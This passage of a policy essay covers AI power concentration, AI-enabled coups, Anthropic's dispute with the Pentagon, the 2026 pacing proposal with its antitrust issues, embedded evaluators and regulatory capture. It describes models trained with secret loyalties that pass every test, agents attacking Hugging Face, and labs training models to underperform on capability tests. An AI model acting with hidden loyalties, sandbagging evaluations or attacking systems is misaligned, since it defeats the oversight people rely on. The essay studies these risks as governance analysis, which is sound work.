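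A proposal in the same discussion is meant to end the race at the frontier without creating a monopoly over AI services. One body would do all the pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. More than five private companies would then adapt the models and sell products built on them. The body couldn't sell anything, lobby, or use its models to influence public opinion, and outsiders would watch it closely.

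Under this plan, capability would be extremely concentrated, but market share would not. Customers could choose among sellers, which could compete on price without competing to train the most dangerous model. However, the sellers would all depend on one supplier, so that supplier would need clear rules about who gets each model and when. Without them, a seller that had annoyed the government might have to wait longer than its competitors.

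The hardest problem is controlling how the body uses a model before handing it over. Its staff would have the strongest AI in the West to themselves for a while, and the proposal also lets them build AI agents for AI research. A ban on using these models for anything else would work only to the extent that it was enforced. The commenter who set out the plan admitted that this part needed more work. Forethought mentions a less drastic alternative that keeps several labs but requires a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This is a form of licensing and has the same problems, but rival labs could still notice if one of them misbehaved.

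### How AI could help a small group seize power

People who want to overthrow a government have usually needed many soldiers to follow their orders and many officials to keep the country running afterwards. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson and Hadshar wrote with Lukas Finnveden, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in an established democracy.

A president or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. The head of an AI lab could do something similar in secret, by training a model that passes every test but later serves its maker. If the army put that model in its robots, the lab would secretly control them. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, gaining power until nobody could resist.

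Aschenbrenner's defence of a government project relies partly on generals being able to refuse illegal orders. Amodei points out that a fully automated drone army might obey such orders, which is a serious problem for this defence. A national project would give political leaders technology that could make the generals' refusal irrelevant, so the old checks would need replacing before the project delivered its most capable systems. This is more urgent given the estimates by nonplus, which put most of the risk of extreme power concentration with heads of government.

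Having several labs helps most against secret loyalties and exclusive access. Rivals have the skill to examine one another's models and a reason to publicise what they find. A group that controls one strong model also has less of an advantage when there are several. But Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty. If the government buys all its AI from one lab, the other labs offer little protection once that lab's model is running the army.

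*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers include rules against helping anyone seize power in their models' instructions and in their contracts with governments. Under its proposals, developers would also have their models audited for secret loyalties, protect the models from tampering by staff, and give several institutions access to their strongest systems. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier labs more closely, and buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers.

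Amodei proposes further limits on governments. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would oversee autonomous weapons, a legal panel might hold an "off switch", and nobody could use fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Anyone the government takes legal action against would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's. He writes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. As one way to limit a company, he cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

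An off switch controlled by a judge is useless if the weapon secretly obeys someone else. The audits for hidden loyalties therefore matter most, but they are also the hardest safeguard to verify, because the loyalties are hidden from the auditors too. Buying from several suppliers is a cruder protection, but it doesn't require anyone to understand a model completely, and a plotter would have to corrupt several companies instead of one.

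### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a private lab can restrain a government. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Press Rundown reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

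The two positions are further apart than they may sound, because a promise to stay within the law still allows much of the mass surveillance that Anthropic was refusing. Amodei notes that US agencies can legally buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI would make this analysis far more revealing.

After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the move unprecedented. President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation shortly before it planned to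 go public.

Two courts have ruled differently on the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to worry that an AI model with too many restrictions could shut down during a military operation.

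In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The dispute was still open when his article was published on 20 November.

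Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab can say no to its government and survive, at least for several months. It also made the disagreement public. If the same researchers had worked for a national project, the argument about surveillance might have happened in a classified meeting. The losing side could have resigned or leaked, but it could not have sued over a lost contract.

But the refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI, because the Pentagon had contracts with other labs. Suppose each supplier independently has an even chance of refusing a particular use. A government with one supplier would be refused half the time, while a government with four would be refused by all of them only about 6% of the time. Having several suppliers protects the public against a plot inside one lab, but it makes any single lab's objection easier to get around. A government that depended on one private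 lab would have to take its objections more seriously, but would also have a much stronger reason to take over the lab.

Size also had mixed effects. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts while losing business, which a small start-up probably couldn't. But because only three companies lead the field, officials could threaten one of them with a couple of designations, and the other two would notice. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If there were thirty leading labs, the government would have had to pressure ten of them to reach the same share of the frontier, and some would probably have refused.

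People who dislike the Pentagon's demands may still be uneasy about a company setting limits on an elected government's army. Aschenbrenner would object that voters shouldn't have to rely on the conscience of a chief executive they can't remove. The judges in Washington had a related practical worry that a supplier's restrictions could make an operation fail, and an army does need to know what its equipment will do.

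Congress could deal with both concerns by deciding which uses are lawful. If it banned bulk analysis of purchased data and the domestic use of autonomous weapons, as Amodei proposes, a contract that allowed all lawful purposes would exclude those uses. The limits would apply to every supplier and to a national project, and the military would know them in advance. Courts would still have to enforce them against the government that controls the AI.

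## The 2026 proposal that leading labs slow down together

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms alone, but a lab that slows down alone mostly lets its rivals get ahead. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the leading labs slow down together. Six days later, people who pay for the labs' chatbots sued four companies, alleging an illegal agreement. Critics suspect the plan is a cartel, an agreement among rivals to compete less at their customers' expense. Whether it would work like one depends on what it limits and for whom.

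### From a conditional offer to a public plan

The idea of a joint pause predates Anthropic's interest in it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

By late June 2026, Anthropic's research institute, the Anthropic Institute, had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the essay's main offer, which was that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause for a time if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in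 advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, rather than a slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers, including Sutskever.

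The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, leaving 18 from all other companies combined. Small labs have fewer people who could sign, but almost none of the people asking for a slowdown worked at the companies that would be trying to catch up during one.

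The signers weren't defying their employers either. The next day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress now, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

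He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive anyone very well or act coherently in the world, so researchers studying those dangers would have had little to work on. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is plausible, but only if the labs use the time for safety research. A limit on capabilities wouldn't force them to, and a lab could spend the time cutting costs or improving sales.

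### Evaluators, common limits and China

In the first of Amodei's three steps, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Without them, a lab could promise to slow down and secretly carry on. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require those rivals to take it too.

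In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support. The step goes well beyond the testing rules he proposed in June, because a lab that passed every test could still have to wait.

The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified. In response to the July statement, IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly recommended that the US government use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

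Amodei said that the steps need not come strictly in order, but taking the first without the second could backfire. If an embedded evaluator announced that one lab's unreleased model was far ahead, the other labs might speed up, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Evaluators could avoid much of this risk by publishing incidents and broken promises but not how capable unreleased models are.

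### The replies and the lawsuit

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably on the day Amodei's essay came out, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei had written that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the labs "or at least" enabled them, and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

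Others were less welcoming. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but he asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Reuters). He thought such companies wanted barriers to entry to protect their position. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. In October David Sacks raised a related worry about smaller companies when he criticised the draft bill he attributed to Anthropic.

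The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, followed on 18 September. Four subscribers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they argue that slower improvement makes those subscriptions worth less. They object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding by itself to do so for safety.

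*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew about the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer argued that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

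The plaintiffs must prove more than that four executives agreed with an essay, because agreeing with it isn't a promise to keep to a particular limit. Lehane's remark may help them most, because it describes companies working together before the essay appeared. But how much it helps depends on what the companies were working on, since a joint method for testing models would be much easier to defend than a shared release schedule.

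### When safety cooperation breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. A promise among competitors to limit output is a classic example, and a joint pause looks a lot like one, since companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

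Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider that it could take years of litigation to find out.

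He uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk depends on the design. In their scheme, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

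If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. The risk is highest if the labs sign a contract to pause together. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and tell the labs when to stop. That is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Whatever makes a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, also helps to prove that the companies made an agreement.

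Much other safety work carries less antitrust risk than a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources as ways for labs to reduce risk together, but thinks fear of antitrust cases may put them off. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for collective safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act spares competitors triple damages if they tell the government about a joint research venture. But it doesn't protect an agreement that restricts the members' other research, so it would cover a shared safety laboratory but not a pause.

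### What guidance or an exemption would change

The companies' request met opposition in Washington. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some in government were more receptive. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* mentions a senior US official who wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress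 had not enacted an exemption by the time the subscribers sued.

The government could help the labs in several ways, and they would leave different people in charge of the pace:

| Measure | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department or advisory opinion from the FTC | The agency tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
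| General guidelines | The agencies explain how they would judge safety agreements | Courts may disagree, and others can still sue |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Labs can make the agreements it covers without antitrust liability | The labs write the terms unless Congress does |
| Law that sets the pace | Labs obey a rule and don't need an agreement | Congress has to write a good rule and pay for its enforcement |

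The difference between guidance and an exemption matters because the *Buist* plaintiffs are private citizens, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't stop them. Winning plaintiffs collect triple damages, so if a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the companies would owe $720 million for a $240 million loss.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gives their answers anonymously. One expert points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another prefers guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law, and objects to weighing safety against lost competition because that is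 beyond the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise. The group was small, but its members reached much the same conclusion for quite different reasons. The Justice Department and the FTC had already opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents to that inquiry asked the agencies to protect safety work.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders labs to stop at certain capability levels, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Such a law would also settle Karpf's question about who sets the pace. Ferguson's worry would remain, since a badly written law can protect incumbents just as well as a private agreement can.

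Europe's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI. Rivals expose one another's mistakes, and customers can leave a careless company. But in models of the AI race, labs also take risks because they fear losing, and customers can't easily tell how carefully a lab trained its model. A rule could keep these benefits of competition while limiting the pressure to take risks if it covered only how fast AI models improve and left labs free to compete on price, reliability and safety.

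### Freezing the ranking or letting rivals catch up

An ordinary cartel restricts supply so that its members can charge more. AI labs could profit from a slowdown without raising prices, because they would save on training, one of their biggest costs, while customers kept paying the same subscription. Investors might welcome those savings. But a slowdown can also cause the leading lab to lose its lead, in which case that lab would have less reason to organise a cartel.

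Suppose a leading lab is three months ahead of its closest rival and 12 months ahead of a newcomer, measured in progress at the normal pace. Suppose too that every lab improves at that pace unless a rule prevents it. A year later, the leader's advantage would be:

| Rule | Over the closest rival | Over the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 months | 12 months |
| Every lab improves at half its normal pace | 3 months | 12 months |
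| Same rule, but the newcomer first waits six months for permission to train | 3 months | 15 months |
| One ceiling for all labs, starting at the leader's level and rising at half the normal pace | 0 | 6 months |
| One ceiling for all labs, fixed for the year | 0 | 0 |

If every lab halves its pace, the ranking stays the same, and a newcomer that was one year from the leader's present level now needs two, so it has to pay its staff for twice as long before it has a comparable product. A common ceiling lets newcomers catch up, because it restrains only labs that have reached it. The effect of a pacing agreement on newcomers therefore depends on whether it limits each lab's growth or sets one maximum for everybody.

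Such a rule could use METR's estimates of the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Felstead cites METR's finding that this length doubles roughly every four months, which means it grows eightfold in a year. A rule that allowed one doubling every eight months would limit annual growth to a factor of about 2.8. If the rule applied to each lab separately, a newcomer whose model could handle three-hour tasks would stay at one-eighth the task length of a leader whose model could handle 24-hour tasks. If the rule instead set a maximum for the whole industry, the newcomer could catch up as fast as its researchers managed.

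Labs could exploit any measure, for instance by training a model to do badly on a capability test or by using more efficient methods to get around a limit on training compute. The measure also has to cover models that labs use internally. If an agreement delayed only releases, customers would see slower progress while the leading labs kept improving their private models and using them to build better ones. That would concentrate capability more than having no agreement.

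Amodei's later proposal for speed limits on recursive self-improvement is more promising in this respect. A limit on automated AI research would mainly restrain the leading labs, because their models are the ones good enough to do the research. Smaller labs could still use ordinary methods to catch up. However, Anthropic already restricts how outsiders can use its best public model to develop frontier AI. If it kept that restriction during a slowdown, it would hold back the smaller labs that the slowdown was meant to leave alone.

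The Anthropic Institute warned that if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe. A common ceiling addresses this only if it also applies to newcomers once they reach it, and if they have evaluators inside their offices too. A small lab might find the evaluators expensive, so under a fair agreement the leading labs would pay for them, or only labs close to the ceiling would need them.

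Foreign developers are harder to deal with. If a Chinese lab is six months behind and keeps its normal pace while American labs slow to half of theirs, it catches up in a year. American labs would then have a strong reason to leave the agreement, so an agreement without China may not last long. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates, which would slow Chinese labs and give American labs more time. With those controls, the plan might let American labs catch up with one another while keeping Chinese labs behind, and China may not want to join on those terms.

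Amodei's words fit more than one of these designs. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have meant that Anthropic intends to stay first, as a suspicious reader will assume, or only that a lab loses less by slowing down when its rivals do too, which is the usual reason for coordinating. If Anthropic accepted a common ceiling that let OpenAI, Google and smaller labs catch up, that would be good evidence for the second reading, because Anthropic would be giving up an advantage that a cartel is supposed to protect.

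### Whether METR is independent enough

Amodei named METR as an example of an organisation that could provide the embedded evaluators. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. This avoids the worst conflict of interest in commercial auditing, where the company under inspection pays the inspector.

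But METR can't evaluate a model unless the lab lets it. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. An organisation in that position can be honest and still omit or soften findings to keep its access. Whatever the true reason for it, OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company, shows that a lab can remove the person an evaluator depends on.

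METR's staff also come from the same small community as the people they would be checking. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Ngo's complaint that the AI safety community relies on like-minded elites applies here, and someone who distrusts the labs has little reason to trust former colleagues of the labs' staff. On the other hand, few people without that background could understand what a frontier lab is doing. METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face attack also embarrassed OpenAI enough for Amodei to use it in September as a main argument for slowing down the industry.

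He compares embedded evaluators to the public officials who work inside some banks as supervisors. A bank can't remove these officials because it dislikes their findings. METR has no such protection, so a lab that volunteers for inspection can presumably withdraw. A law could protect evaluators by giving them a right of access and a right to publish, and by letting a public body choose who goes to which lab.

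Putting the same organisation inside every leading lab would also let its staff see all the competitors' unreleased work. If they passed on what one lab was planning, they could help the labs coordinate in a way antitrust law forbids. Separate teams for each lab would reduce this risk, as would a strict rule against sharing anything except dangers that others need to know about.

### From the White House accord to December

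The government responded to the labs with an agreement that does not limit the speed of AI development. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "morally binding" commitment, which President Trump published as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and which is also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

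In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a route to self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signers took on little antitrust risk, because hiring auditors and tightening internal controls doesn't restrict what a company sells.

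Amodei (2026) gave the accord more credit in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that evaluators had by then started work at Anthropic. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments would need some such channel before they could discuss an agreement on pace, though a hotline falls far short of one.

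He then proposed that Congress turn the plan into a law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Legislation comes closer to what antitrust lawyers recommend, since labs would be following a public rule. Amodei said that Anthropic had meanwhile taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

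Meanwhile, companies kept making joint promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten principles for "human-centred" AI in early December, after a meeting King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

There was little sign of a slowdown. OpenAI released an improved version of Astra in November, two months after the original. That same month, Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster" and that AI was overtaking people in one field after another. He also conceded that Anthropic's strategy has conflicting effects, because a leading lab has more influence over how others behave but also speeds up the whole field. Like any lab in Gan's model, Anthropic would be tempted to speed up even if Amodei's September essay was entirely sincere.

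## Testing the charge of regulatory capture

The suspicion that labs want to slow down for profit is one version of the broader charge of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry's interests rather than the public's. Sacks, on the political right, has made this charge. On the left, Noah (2026) argues for regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

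### Why a company might want rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give companies things they can't easily get on their own, such as subsidies, protection from new competitors, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. Airlines are a standard American example. The Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carrier for 40 years, as the conservative commentator Erick Erickson recalls in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026).

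Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 250 million people $3 each. The public loses $750 million in total, while the companies gain $500 million. But each company can justify spending millions on lobbyists, and hardly anyone will write to a senator about $3.

AI seems prone to regulatory capture because a few companies have most of the money, the technology changes quickly, and officials depend on the companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists these conditions as reasons to expect capture. But Stigler's theory works best when the companies in an industry want the same thing, and AI companies have paid for campaigns on opposite sides.

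Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how a self-serving rule can look respectable. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited when the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, and the two groups never had to meet. The free-market think tank R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

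Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers explains how people who sincerely support a rule can help others profit from it. It doesn't show that the rule is bad, since a ban on Sunday liquor sales could reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers at the same time. The story also applies only when someone stands to profit from the rule. Most of the leading labs opposed California's SB 1047, the strictest American AI bill of its time, so that bill had many sincere supporters but few companies hoping to profit from it.

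### Four claims and a standard of proof

An accusation of capture usually combines four claims:

- A company supports a rule.
- The rule benefits the company.
- The company caused the rule.
- The rule leaves the public worse off.

Any of these can be true without the others. A lab may endorse a bill that would have passed anyway. A company may profit from a rule it fought, because the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. A company may also push through a rule that benefits both itself and everyone else, as a seat belt maker might.

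In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a standard of proof for claims of capture. Someone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that evidence could prove them wrong. They then have to show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately acted to cause that shift. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter's related point that showing a rule matches one group's wishes doesn't establish capture.

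This standard is hard to meet because companies do much of their persuading in private. Failing to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't happened, and a legislator can reasonably act on suspicion when deciding how closely to read a lab's draft. But anyone who claims that capture has already happened should have to meet the standard.

### What experts feared in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The published summary of *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*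 gives these as the most common answers:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with lawmakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research that suits the company |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
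| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Experts identified donations and gifts as an important channel in only four interviews. The interviews preceded the election spending of 2026, so the ranking might be different now. The counts also show how many experts brought up a channel, which may not match how much it affected policy.

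Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers had yet to make a commercial success of their products, so they weren't trying to protect themselves from competitors. That reason no longer holds, since the leading labs now have large businesses to protect. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The third, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much as they do.

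Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They also disagreed about what good policy would be, naming 14 different public-interest goals between them. This disagreement makes Carpenter and Moss's standard hard to apply to AI, because a rule that sacrifices innovation for safety would serve the public interest under some interviewees' goals and work against it under others'.

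### Capture that weakens rules

An industry can capture its regulator without keeping out competitors. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes a federal investigation that found the agency overseeing offshore drilling had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies it regulated. The companies benefited because inspectors approved paperwork they should have questioned.

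In AI, the equivalent would be a law that exempts the main developers, an agency without the staff to enforce its rules, or a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of Cédric O, a former French minister who had become involved with Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

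New York's RAISE Act is another possible case of regulatory capture. Companies asked for changes to the bill, and the governor then weakened it in the direction they wanted before signing it. That is more evidence than most critics can offer when they say a safety rule protects established companies from competition. Proving capture would still require showing that the companies' pressure caused the change and that the original bill would have served the public better.

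In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 "mechanisms". The most common involved shaping public debate and evading laws such as those on copyright and privacy. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles. Companies seeking a licensing system to protect themselves would have little reason to make that argument.

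These counts can't show how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure its extent or test what caused it. They chose 25 of the 100 articles because those articles discussed capture, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. They also counted lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not it changed a rule. Two people labelled each article, and their initial labels had no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100, though they later settled their differences by discussion.

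Tran and colleagues examined something narrower, the evidence sent to US agencies. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI, leaving out very short comments and mass mailings. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. One theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, but if that were happening here, business comments should have contained the most evidence.

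This doesn't clear the companies of the charge. Public comments are only one way to reach officials, and a company that can arrange a private meeting has less need to cite sources in a comment. The business category includes firms of every kind, so we can infer little from it about the frontier labs. Companies may also leave legal citations to trade associations, which usually represent them and which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

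Groups other than AI labs might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulation that shields them from competitors. It predicts that many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would try to sway a central AI regulator because AI threatens their incomes. A rule forbidding AI to give legal advice, for example, could protect lawyers but harm both the labs and the public.

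### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurement of how a technology rule affected competition comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced from 25 May 2018, made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as selling advertising and measuring audiences.

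In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because of vendors that handle personal data. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

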